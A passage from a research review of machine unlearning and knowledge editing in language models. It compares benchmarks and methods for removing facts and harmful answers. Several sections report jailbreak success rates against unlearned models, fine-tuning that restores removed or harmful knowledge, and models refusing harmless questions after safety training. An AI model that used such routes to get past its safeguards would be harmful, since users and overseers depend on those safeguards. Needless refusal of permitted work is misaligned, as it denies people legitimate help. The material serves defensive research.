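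The score for neighbouring answers excludes the supporting facts, so a method isn't penalised if the model forgets who Ginny's parents are. A full account of collateral damage would include that loss. The experiment also tests only whether an unlearned model still knows the facts needed to deduce the target, not whether it can make the deduction.

A cut can break only the chains that the search finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a graph built from the novels contained 2,794. The figures for Qwen were 2,618 and 3,197. Wang and colleagues think missed chains may partly explain why the average share of broken chains on Qwen fell from 92% to 73% when the number of targets rose from 100 to 200.

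A removed fact can also come back. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied seven unlearning methods to a three-billion-parameter Llama model, and each reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts to 0%. In the most damaging test, further training raised accuracy to 76% for RMU and 19% for negative preference optimisation. The neurons that had supported the old answers mostly kept their influence, while others had begun to suppress those answers. Suppressing a supporting fact in this way would block a deduction only while the suppression lasts.

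### How GONE separates forgetting from damage

*GONE* takes facts from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday relations such as what a tool is used for. Its Wikidata tests include direct questions, rewordings, inverse questions and questions of two or three hops. Unlearning trains only on the direct questions, so the other questions measure how far forgetting spreads.

The facts to be retained are about the same subject as the target, but their objects must be more than three links from the target's object, and their relations must belong to a different family. The benchmark also checks that no short path connects the two objects. If a method is meant to remove where someone won an award, the person's birthplace may be in the retain set. Losing the birthplace would clearly be collateral damage, because the model can forget the target without losing it. However, this design excludes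 the supporting facts, so it can't measure the damage that deep unlearning is meant to cause.

These are the results on Wikidata questions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent. The forgetting scores are 100% minus the word overlap with the right answer:

| Method | Direct forgetting | Inverse forgetting | Multi-hop forgetting | Retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.4 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 72.8 |
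| Gradient ascent | 23.5 | 23.6 | 15.5 | 74.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 63.5 | 20.9 | 40.6 | 93.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.7 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| WISE | 32.4 | 44.5 | 22.9 | 59.1 |
| NEDS | 100.0 | 72.5 | 100.0 | 69.8 |

Negative preference optimisation removed most of the direct answers but few of the answers to inverse questions. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that changing a fact in one direction leaves the other direction unchanged. Negative preference optimisation also seems to have raised the score on retained answers by 21 points. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model those facts, so the score probably depends partly on how an answer is worded.

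NEDS, the method introduced with the GONE benchmark, combines negative preference optimisation with training that preserves ten neighbouring facts. DUMIC does nearly the reverse by looking for neighbouring facts to remove. Both aim at deep unlearning, but a model can fail every multi-hop question and still retain all the facts from which a user could deduce the target. GONE would score that as a success, even though it would fail Wu and colleagues' definition of deep unlearning.

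### Forward and backward tests

Wang and colleagues argue that multi-hop editing and deep unlearning work in opposite directions. Multi-hop editing changes a premise and checks whether its consequences change too, while deep unlearning starts from the target fact and works back to the premises that support it.

This describes Wu and colleagues' work and the compositionality questions in RippleEdits well, but there are tests of both kinds in both fields:

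| Field | Forward: what follows from the target | Backward: what the target follows from |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | RippleEdits, MQuAKE | ThinkEval |
| Unlearning | MQuAKE's chains as reused by Choi and colleagues | EDU-RELAT, DUMIC |

*FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also tests unlearning with multi-hop questions, here about famous people. It checks whether a method removes connected knowledge while sparing facts that only look related. Yang, Kim and colleagues call failure on either count "superficial unlearning", which is broader than Wu and colleagues' definition. A method that removed all facts of both kinds would count as deep under Wu and colleagues' definition but superficial under FaithUn's.

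The logical generalisation tests in RippleEdits don't fit neatly into either direction. Because "sibling" is symmetric, an edited sibling fact and its reverse imply each other. Another rule changes a person's mother to their new sibling's mother, and one could deduce from the shared mother that the two are siblings. RippleEdits therefore tests some premises, but it doesn't search for them systematically. Its relation specificity questions may even require the model to keep some premises, such as the hospital from which it could deduce Prince's birthplace.

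Logic also connects the two directions. If a set of premises implies an old fact and an edit makes that fact false, at least one of the premises must be false too. Backward testing therefore follows the consequences of denying the fact. Logic doesn't determine which premise must change, so an editing benchmark, which usually needs one correct new answer, can't easily score this. Deep unlearning only requires the model to forget at least one of the premises.

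*ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) runs a backward test on edited models. In its main example, AlphaEdit changes Harry Potter's school in Llama-3-8B from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another wizarding school. Efficacy was 100%, but the model could still produce the facts that Harry belongs to Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts. Of 100 chains leading from Harry to Hogwarts, 80 remained active after the edit. The standard for "active" seems low, since a direct question counted as active even though the model gave the old answer in only one of five attempts.

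They measure leakage with a score called indirect fact recovery (IFR). For a chain i of nᵢ questions, let pᵢⱼ be the probability of the original answer to question j before the edit, and p′ᵢⱼ the probability afterwards. Then

$$
\text{IFR}=\frac{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\prod_{j}\frac{p'_{ij}}{p_{ij}}}{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}
$$

A score of 1 means the chains are as strong as before, and 0 means they are all broken. Shorter chains get more weight. The score multiplies the fraction of its original probability that each answer in a chain keeps, so small losses compound. If five answers each keep 90%, the chain keeps only 59%. Low leakage along long chains can therefore result from widespread mild damage alone.

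The preservation score averages the same ratio over facts whose subject is not the edited one. These are results for Llama-3-8B over all 1,406 chains in the benchmark:

| Method | Efficacy | Leakage (IFR) | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 95.8% | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| MEMIT | 79.2% | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| PRUNE | 87.5% | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| ROME | 83.3% | 0.13 | 0.69 |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT preserved related knowledge but left the old fact easy to recover, while ROME and PRUNE made the old fact harder to recover but preserved less related knowledge. The two scores partly depend on the same facts. For example, the fact that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts can be used to deduce an old fact, but it is also knowledge the model should keep. Removing it improves the score for preventing recovery and worsens the score for preserving related knowledge.

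A method could avoid the conflict here by changing the facts about Harry himself, such as his house, because the preservation score leaves these out. This would break the chains. The equivalent in the Weasley example would be removing the facts about who Ron's father, mother and brother are. None of the tested methods achieved both low leakage and high preservation.

### Hazardous knowledge and its harmless parts

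Family relationships suit deep unlearning unusually well. They fit into triples, the rules for deducing one from another are simple, and most facts follow from several others. But hazardous knowledge is largely procedural and includes knowing what to do when a step fails. Nobody has a complete set of rules for deducing such knowledge, so nobody can calculate its deductive closure.

Whether a fact can be deduced also depends on the reasoner. Baser and colleagues allow for this by defining an edit as deep up to n steps, where the user chooses n. Removing enough facts to block short chains of reasoning may still leave longer ones intact. If models become better at combining what they know, they will be able to deduce more from the same retained facts, and removals that were once sufficient may no longer be.

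Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge from capability. A piece of knowledge can be a single fact, while a capability comes from combining many pieces, often from different fields. Each piece may be harmless and widely useful. A model that has lost a dangerous procedure might therefore rebuild it from ordinary science it kept. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove some of that science too, which would harm legitimate uses.

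Let S be all the harmless facts that a model should keep. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, if the target k is in Ω(S, R), meaning that it can be deduced from S with the rules R, no method can remove k completely and keep all of S. The method must remove at least one harmless fact from every way of deducing k from S, so the least possible collateral damage is the smallest set of harmless facts whose removal blocks all of these deductions. If k does not follow from S, complete removal without collateral damage is possible in principle.

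The argument therefore depends on how much hazardous knowledge follows from harmless knowledge. Barez and colleagues give examples, such as rebuilding a security exploit from basic programming concepts, but they don't measure how often models can do this. This amount probably differs between fields. In cybersecurity, a model that can run code can test its guesses easily. In biology and chemistry, some details come only from experiments. An attacker may be able to work out what to try from textbook knowledge but not which attempts will work, so removing those details could set the attacker back even if the model keeps its textbook knowledge.

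How much ordinary science the model loses also depends on whether there is a bottleneck, meaning a fact that the dangerous procedure needs but ordinary science seldom uses. Removing such a fact would do little harm. If the procedure can be deduced from basic science by many separate routes, as a sibling relationship can be deduced from other family relationships, the model would lose much more. No published study seems to have measured this for hazardous knowledge.

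Forget and retain texts often overlap, even in simpler material. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined an unlearning benchmark based on news articles and the Harry Potter books, and found that about a third of the facts they extracted from the forget text also appeared in the retain text. An unlearned model should still know those facts, so counting them as leakage makes unlearning look less complete than it is. *DUSK* (2025) found that almost all the methods it tested substantially damaged knowledge shared by the two sets, and most damaged it more than knowledge found only in the retain set. Unlearning hazardous knowledge would put basic biology at the same risk.

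Some researchers favour removing more knowledge despite the drawbacks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, argue that gradient-ascent methods overlook logically related knowledge, and propose removing it along with the target. This has a further disadvantage for dual-use subjects. Barez and colleagues point out that a model needs some knowledge of security flaws to recognise and avoid them in its own code.

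Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to avoid the damage by restricting the directions in which weights can change. The method pairs hazardous requests with harmless ones from the same field, records the model's activations on the harmless ones, and finds the main directions of those activations, which form the columns of a matrix V. It then replaces each weight change ΔW with ΔW(I − VVᵀ). For any activation h in the span of these directions, ΔW(I − VVᵀ)h = 0, so the layer's output for h does not change. This resembles AlphaEdit's projection, but it protects harmless questions close to the hazardous ones instead of general facts.

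These are the results for the version that trains the model, before and after, in per cent:

| Model | Complies with hazardous requests | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

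All four models still answered nearly all the matched harmless requests. This is limited evidence that they kept the relevant knowledge, because the score counts any compliant answer, even an incorrect one.

On Qwen, the method made the model refuse most hazardous requests but barely reduced the knowledge that WMDP tests. Ronchetti acknowledges this limitation. SmolLM hardly ever refused such requests before or after the method was applied. Only Granite's WMDP score fell close to the level of random guessing, and its MMLU score fell by 20 points.

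These results are consistent with the argument by Barez and colleagues but don't prove it. Where the method spared harmless abilities, it changed what the model would write more than the knowledge stored in it, and where it removed a large part of the hazardous knowledge, it also damaged general ability. However, Granite's losses could come from a crude intervention in a small model. A stronger test would again use an invented field of science, with the researchers deciding how many harmless routes lead to each target. If a method damaged harmless knowledge even when there were no such routes, the method would be at fault. If damage or incomplete removal appeared only when routes existed, and grew with their number, that would be good evidence for the argument.

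## Unlearning that spreads from one harmful question to others

Deep unlearning depends on finding the facts that support a target and removing enough of them. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning can spread without such a search. They trained models to unlearn their answers to 100 harmful questions, and the models also stopped answering harmful questions that were not in the training data. They call this a "ripple effect" and consider it desirable.

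They aim to defend against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful answers from a model trained to refuse. "Harmful" is much broader here than hazardous knowledge and includes theft, harassment and misinformation.

### Training on 100 questions

The questions come from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues randomly chose 100 of its 200 standard requests for training and kept the other 100 for testing. Each training question came with a refusal written by GPT-4o and a harmful answer written by a model without safeguards. They added 1,000 harmless conversations as a retain set and left jailbreaks out of the training data.

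Their method, Safe Unlearning, minimises

$$
\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]\;-\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{refusal}\mid x)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{helpful answer}\mid x')\big]
$$

where x is a harmful question, x′ a harmless one, and r the probability of the harmful answer divided by its probability in the original model. The first term is negative preference optimisation, apart from a constant factor. The second teaches the model to refuse, and without it the model responded to harmful questions with repetitive nonsense. The third protects general ability. Dropping it cut Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score from 6.78 to 3.23 out of 10, but its MMLU score only from 67.4% to 66.3%.

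They compared Safe Unlearning with four other methods. Refusal training uses only the refusals and the harmless conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer the refusal to the harmful answer, and a smaller β widens the gap between the two. The other two methods were RMU and Circuit Breaker. Circuit Breaker changes the activations for harmful answers so that they are at right angles to the original activations.

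The paper reports over 100 runs, but these combine models, jailbreaks and defences. The main comparison involves only 14 trained models.

### Results on unseen questions

The table gives the share of the 100 unseen questions that got a harmful answer, averaged over five kinds of jailbreak. It also gives the model's refusal rate on 250 questions from the XSTest set that look dangerous but are harmless.

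| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless questions refused | Mistral-7B, harmful answers | Mistral-7B, harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.8% | 4.0% | 84.0% | 2.8% |
| Refusal training | 71.5% | 4.4% | 67.7% | 5.6% |
| DPO, large β | 32.0% | 8.8% | 19.1% | 17.6% |
| DPO, small β | 3.2% | 35.6% | 5.3% | 24.4% |
| RMU | 5.7% | 11.6% | 22.1% | 2.0% |
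| Circuit Breaker | 3.6% | 5.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.2% | 29.6% | 7.3% | 7.2% |

The paper's main claim is that harmful answers to unseen questions fall from more than 70% to less than 10%. This holds for these averages on both models with Safe Unlearning, Circuit Breaker and DPO with a small β. Individual jailbreaks could still succeed more often, and one kind got harmful answers from Mistral on 26% of the unseen questions after Safe Unlearning. Unlearning spread almost completely on Llama, where the average rate of harmful answers was 4.2% for both the training questions and the unseen ones.

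General ability hardly changed, with MMLU scores at most 1.6 points lower for any method. The side effect appeared on XSTest, where Llama refused almost 30% of the harmless questions after Safe Unlearning.

The starting rates may be somewhat inflated. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the undefended models on the harmless conversations to make the comparison fair, and they note that this can weaken existing safeguards. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rival method, tested Safe Unlearning on two other Llama models with a mixed set of jailbreaks. Harmful answers fell from 21.2% to 13.5% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 16.4% to 15.7% on Llama-3-8B. Models that start with good safeguards seem to gain much less from Safe Unlearning.

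### Explanations for the spread

Zhang and colleagues suggest that harmful answers share stock phrases and practical steps even when the questions have little in common, and that the model represents these answers similarly.

To test the first two ideas, the researchers looked at how unlearning changed the probability of individual words. For one unseen harmful question, the probability of "Here", as in "Here are some ways", fell from 23% to almost zero. It stayed at 93% for a question about business etiquette in Japan, so the model had lost the phrase only in harmful contexts. Answers about several crimes include using false identity papers, and the probability of this step in an unseen answer fell from 15% to less than one in a million. But the probability of a word they class as unseen in training also fell, from 51% to 0.004%, so shared wording can't be the whole explanation. These are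 selected examples, though they also checked by hand that most unseen answers followed the pattern.

For the third idea, they plotted the original model's activations in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless answers formed separate clusters. Jailbroken versions of a question landed far from the plain version, which would explain why training a model to refuse plain questions protects it so poorly. The plots are weaker evidence about the spread of unlearning, because the harmless answers were responses to harmless questions, so the clusters could partly reflect subject matter. A plot also can't show that similarity causes forgetting to spread. A better test would check whether the unseen answers closest to the training answers lose the most probability.

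The random split also makes the paper's title a little misleading. Each broad type of harm almost certainly appears in both halves of HarmBench, so the experiment doesn't separately test whether unlearning spreads from theft to bomb-making.

Two other studies trained on one type of harm and tested on others. *DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) adapted the editing method MEMIT to link harmful words to a fixed refusal. Editing Llama-2-7B on a single HarmBench category often reduced harmful answers in the other categories too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) zeroed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, choosing those that supported harmful answers but not ordinary tasks. The study excluded prompts that belonged to both the training and test categories. Zeroing weights chosen from malware examples alone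 also substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. This is the best evidence for a shared mechanism, because the study intervened directly on that mechanism.

### Where the spread stops

Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning spreads poorly for three kinds of harm. The first is harm that draws on scattered knowledge. Two articles denying a historical atrocity can use entirely different arguments, so unlearning one does little to stop the model from producing the other, whereas two sets of instructions for the same dangerous device share most of their steps.

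They found the other two by running a jailbreak on 240 questions from AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 16 categories of risk. Unlearning often failed on subtle harms, such as a request to sort profiles by nationality, where no particular piece of knowledge makes the answer harmful. It also often failed where the harm depends on intent or policy, such as a request to build a chemical sprayer. The exact rates are unreliable because each category had only 15 questions, but the failures fit the explanation that unlearning's spread depends on what the answers have in common.

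Unlearning can also fail to spread to disguised questions. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, used gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples while training four small models on medical data. The models then gave no harmful answers to two sets of plain harmful questions, but jailbreak versions of the questions still succeeded 21% to 42% of the time. More examples evidently don't guarantee a wider spread. This result doesn't directly contradict Zhang and colleagues, because it came from a different loss and medical training alone weakened the models' safeguards.

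### Lost knowledge or unwillingness to answer

A jailbreak score counts harmful answers, so it falls both when a model loses the knowledge and when it retains the knowledge but won't or can't write it down. Ronchetti's Qwen model, for example, became much less compliant but kept nearly all its WMDP accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. On harmful answers to the unseen questions, Llama's perplexity was 1.7 originally, 1.7 after refusal training and about 590,000 after Safe Unlearning. The typical probability of each word therefore fell from 58% to about two in a million after Safe Unlearning, so the method does more than teach the model to open with a refusal. But its loss function directly lowers the probability of harmful answers, so high perplexity shows that the training worked and spread to other questions.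 It doesn't show that the facts are gone. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) calls this kind of result likelihood suppression and distinguishes it from unlearning proper.

One of the tests does concern knowledge, and it suggests that the models keep much of it. GPT-4o wrote 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned answers, such as how a city's water supply works. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. The damage to related harmless knowledge that RippleBench measures seems largely absent here. The test can't show whether the dangerous details survive, because no question covers them.

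Retraining is more informative. After Orgad and colleagues disabled harmful answers, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored them, although some of the restored answers had the right structure without usable content. The altered models could also still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers. But when the researchers prevented them from refusing, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. So the ability to write a harmful answer is partly separate from both the knowledge behind it and the willingness to give it. A model could lose that ability for bomb-making after training on theft, even though the two subjects share few facts. This seems to explain the spread more plausibly than a loss of facts about bombs.

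Safe Unlearning combines a forgetting loss with refusal training, and these may differ in how thoroughly they remove knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that models trained only to refuse questions about TOFU's invented authors recovered nearly all the target information within a few steps of further training. Models trained with a forgetting loss, either gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation, recovered less. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on the unseen HarmBench questions.

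Asking a model whether it knows the answer also can't show whether it is ignorant or has learned to be reluctant. *Leak@k* (2025) added an "I don't know" option to WMDP's biology questions. The original model chose it 12% of the time, an RMU model 63% and a model treated with negative preference optimisation 94%. Pan and Wang's second-answer test suggests a good deal of reluctance after negative preference optimisation.

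The two kinds of refusal also look similar in a model's activations. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared questions that models can't answer with questions they shouldn't answer, each matched with an answerable version. The shift in activations from answering to refusing was similar in both cases, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the most similar layer. Differences emerged mainly in later layers, so a researcher would need to look there to tell which kind an unlearned model's refusals resemble.

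A cleaner experiment would separately report refusals, WMDP accuracy, and WMDP accuracy after retraining, as *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) does. If unlearning answers about theft lowered all three scores for hazardous biology, that would be good evidence that the loss of knowledge had spread.

### Generalisation within a broad scope

If the intended edit is "do not answer harmful questions", an editing researcher would call this spread generalisation, because every harmful question is in scope, including those outside the training set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure it as "defense generalization" in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. They edited Mistral-7B with a single harmful prompt and its safe response, then tested it on other harmful questions with other jailbreaks. Safe responses rose from 49% to 94%. If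 the intended edit were only "forget how to steal", the same spread would be a failure of locality.

Unlearning that spreads broadly still needs a limit. Sasaki and colleagues' method, for example, makes a model forget everything outside a chosen field such as medicine. Jailbreaks then succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, so the unlearning spread almost perfectly across harmful questions, but the model also lost every harmless subject outside that field.

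Signal detection theory offers a way to check the edge. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use it to separate a model's ability to tell harmful from harmless questions from its general readiness to refuse. With H for the share of harmful questions refused, F for the share of harmless ones refused, and z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

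$$
d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]
$$

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse. Applying this to the Llama results above, and counting every response that wasn't harmful as a refusal, gives:

| Method | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.92 | 1.29 |
| DPO, large β | 1.82 | 0.44 |
| DPO, small β | 2.22 | −0.74 |
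| Safe Unlearning | 2.26 | −0.60 |
| Circuit Breaker | 3.43 | −0.09 |

All four methods improved discrimination (d′), so the spread is not just indiscriminate refusal. But lowering β in DPO changed response bias (c) by 1.18 and d′ by only 0.40, which suggests that much of the extra protection came from refusing more readily. Circuit Breaker's lead is less certain because it often produces nonsense instead of a refusal, and a count of refusals would miss harmless questions that got nonsense.

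The calculation also compares jailbroken harmful questions with plain harmless ones. A proper locality test would apply the same jailbreaks to the harmless questions and compare each answer with the original model's, since an answer can get worse without becoming a refusal.

The harmless questions should also be very close to the harmful ones. In *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), an editor called SERAC scored 89% for preserving answers about neighbouring subjects, but only 33% on unrelated questions about the edited subject. SERAC's classifier had apparently learned to react to the subject's name. A model that refuses anything mentioning explosives would fail in the same way. The questions could follow *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which pairs requests that differ only in whether they ask the model to explain an event or institution or to argue for a harmful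 position about it. The pairs should include subjects that models often refuse to discuss, because Orgad and colleagues found that their altered models refused more harmless questions about financial advice.

No such pair can show where unlearning should stop spreading for requests like the one about the chemical sprayer, because someone first has to decide whether the request is in scope.

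## Editing and unlearning methods run on the same tests

Editing and unlearning are hard to compare when each field uses its own models, data and scores. GONE avoided part of this problem by running two editing methods, AlphaEdit and WISE, on an unlearning test. Two other studies focus on the comparison. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li et al.) uses editing methods to remove facts, and *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo et al.) compares how far the effects of editing and unlearning spread through related facts.

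### Removing a fact by editing in a refusal

Li and colleagues use editing methods to remove knowledge by making the new answer a refusal, such as "I don't know". They tested five editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, WISE and GRACE, which stores edits in a separate list without changing the original weights. The four unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO with refusals as the preferred answers, and a version of gradient ascent that keeps retain-set answers close to the original ones.

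One dataset contains 217 questions from TOFU about real authors and world facts, which the models had learned in their original training. The task was to remove the answers to 40 of these questions. The other dataset, PISTOL, contains 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts. The models were fine-tuned on these and then had to forget 20.

The clearest of the study's four scores is word overlap (ROUGE-1), the share of words in the old answer that also appear in the model's answer. The others use the probability of the old answer and the rank of its tokens among the model's predictions. Probability is a poor measure of how much was removed. After gradient ascent, Llama-2-7B's answers to the forget questions contained none of the words in the old answers, yet its probability score was 0.59. The score was lower, at 0.35, after GRACE, which removed much less.

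The table gives word overlap on the forget questions, then on the retain questions. Before unlearning, overlap on the real facts was 0.82 for Llama-2-7B and 0.86 for Mistral-7B. On the contracts it was 1.00 for both models.

| Method | Llama-2, real facts | Mistral, real facts | Llama-2, contracts | Mistral, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
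| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

Li and colleagues combine the two numbers as 1 − forget + retain. A perfect method would score 2, while an unchanged model and a completely broken one would both score about 1. On Llama-2's real facts, the editing methods AlphaEdit and WISE scored 1.61 and 1.48, and the unlearning method gradient difference scored 1.32. They conclude that the two editing methods beat all the unlearning methods on knowledge from original training. But for Mistral the same formula gives 1.52 for gradient difference, 1.40 for AlphaEdit and 1.08 for WISE, so the conclusion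 holds for only one of the two models in the table.

The unlearning methods mostly did better on the contracts. Li and colleagues suggest this is because models store fine-tuned knowledge differently. AlphaEdit's safeguard may also matter, because it covers a sample of facts from Wikipedia and so offers little protection to the invented contracts.

To test generalisation, the researchers had GPT-4 reword the 40 forget questions for Llama-2. Overlap with the old answers rose from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit, from 0.30 to 0.42 for gradient difference, from 0.36 to 0.52 for DPO and from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE. WISE's large rise fits its design, because a reworded question may not resemble the edit closely enough for the router to redirect it.

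AlphaEdit, WISE and gradient difference all worked well on longer lists of up to 100 facts. With 80 facts, the combined score was 1.64 for AlphaEdit and 1.60 for gradient difference, so most of AlphaEdit's advantage had disappeared. ROME and MEMIT broke Llama-2 when removing 40 facts, but they worked on 80, with scores of 1.62 and 1.63, once the researchers joined the questions in groups of five and gave each group a single refusal. Ordinary edits can't use this shortcut because each question needs its own answer.

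A removal can also pass an unlearning test but fail an editing test. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model changed by AlphaEdit answered "204 years ago." This counts as a success in an unlearning score because the answer doesn't name Jane Austen. It would count as a failure in an efficacy score, since the model should have refused to answer. Twenty people rated the models' answers for trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and AlphaEdit averaged 1.9, compared with 2.6 for DPO and 3.2 for WISE. Using refusals that the model had written for each question raised AlphaEdit's rating to 2.0 and lowered WISE's to 2.9.

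Neither dataset contains hazardous knowledge, so these results are only weak evidence of whether editing could remove it. Every fact in them had a known question and a short answer, whereas RMU trains on research papers and has to affect questions that nobody wrote down in advance. To use an editing method, a developer would have to turn those papers into a very long list of questions, and know-how may not fit that format. WISE and GRACE would also be unsuitable for models with public weights, because the original weights still contain the knowledge.

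### How far each kind of change spreads

KnowledgeSmith covers biology, economics, history and physics. GPT-4o generated a three-level knowledge graph for each subject. Root questions are broad, such as what the DNA double helix is. Intermediate questions cover its role, such as how it changed molecular biology, and leaf questions cover details or applications, such as its effect on forensic science. The boundaries between levels are loose. For example, the question of when scientists discovered the double helix is a leaf question in the paper's overview but a root question in its list of templates.

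Luo and colleagues changed one fact at a time, using 1 to 10,000 training examples, in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They edited with AlphaEdit and unlearned with ReLearn, which trains a model on replacement answers. Both methods were meant to install a new fact, so the study compares two ways of rewriting knowledge. Each test question has four options. Some questions ask for the fact directly or in reverse, some require a chain of facts, and others add background text, conflicting claims or a choice between two candidates.

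Two measures describe the spread over a set Q of related questions:

$$
\text{collateral change}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q} d\big(p'_x,\,p_x\big),\qquad
\text{residual retention}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y'_x=\hat y_x\big]
$$

Here pₓ and p′ₓ are the model's output probabilities before and after the change, ŷₓ and ŷ′ₓ are its chosen answers, and d is any measure of difference. Collateral change ranged from about 18% to 28% and residual retention from about 72% to 82%. Luo and colleagues conclude that the effects of editing spread too far and those of unlearning don't spread far enough.

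These figures only weakly support that conclusion. If d records only whether the chosen answer changed, the two measures always add up to 100%, and the ranges fit that pattern. In practice, the researchers estimated both measures from accuracy on multi-hop questions, using 100% minus accuracy as collateral change for editing and accuracy itself as residual retention for unlearning. Suppose an edited model and an unlearned model both answer 75% of these questions correctly. The edited model then has a collateral change of 25% and the unlearned model a residual retention of 75%, so the same behaviour is counted as evidence that editing spreads and that unlearning fails to spread.

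It is also unclear whether a related answer should change. Luo and colleagues count multi-hop questions among those whose answers should change. But one of their examples, where the target fact is the year of the US Declaration of Independence, asks which events or congresses led to the signing. Changing the year needn't change that answer, so a model that still gives the same answer may be showing good locality.

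Their study of answers to open questions is better evidence, because it counts different failures separately:

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The change spreads too far | 35% | 15% |
| Old knowledge remains | 20% | 35% |
| Answers contradict one another | 30% | 12% |
| Unrelated tasks get worse | 18% | 10% |
| The model follows instructions less well | 22% | 18% |

This supports the claimed asymmetry, but the two interventions differed in strength. Accuracy on questions about the changed subject reached 50 to 60% in economics after editing, but never more than 30% after unlearning, and guessing would give 25%. With ten training examples, Llama-3-8B scored 25% after editing and 16.7% after unlearning. A change that has barely taken effect can't spread far, which may partly explain why unlearning appeared to spread less.

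The study's comparison of internal representations also makes it doubtful that unlearning is gentler than editing. On a normalised scale from 0 to 1, similarity to the original model after 100 training examples was 0.80 for editing and 0.57 for unlearning. Unlearning had therefore altered the representations more, even though the new fact rarely appeared in the answers.

The effect of level is also unclear, because the paper reports the worst over-spreading at the higher levels of the graph in its introduction but at the lower levels in its results section. A fairer comparison would first adjust both methods until they produced the new fact equally often. It would then score implied changes separately from facts that should stay the same, as RippleEdits does.

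### What a model should say after removal

A refusal, an ordinary wrong answer and noise all meet the basic goal of unlearning, so we can't use that goal to decide which one a model should give.

Li and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should refuse, because it should respond as the original would to something it had never learned, and models that follow instructions usually admit ignorance. Results in *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) cast doubt on the claim that such models usually admit ignorance. Before any intervention, Qwen2.5-14B answered 43% of the WMDP biology questions correctly and 57% incorrectly when given no answer options, and refused only 0.5%. When this model doesn't know something, it nearly always gives a wrong answer. A model retrained without the hazardous papers would probably do the same, so using a retrained model as the standard seems to favour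 ordinary wrong answers over refusals.

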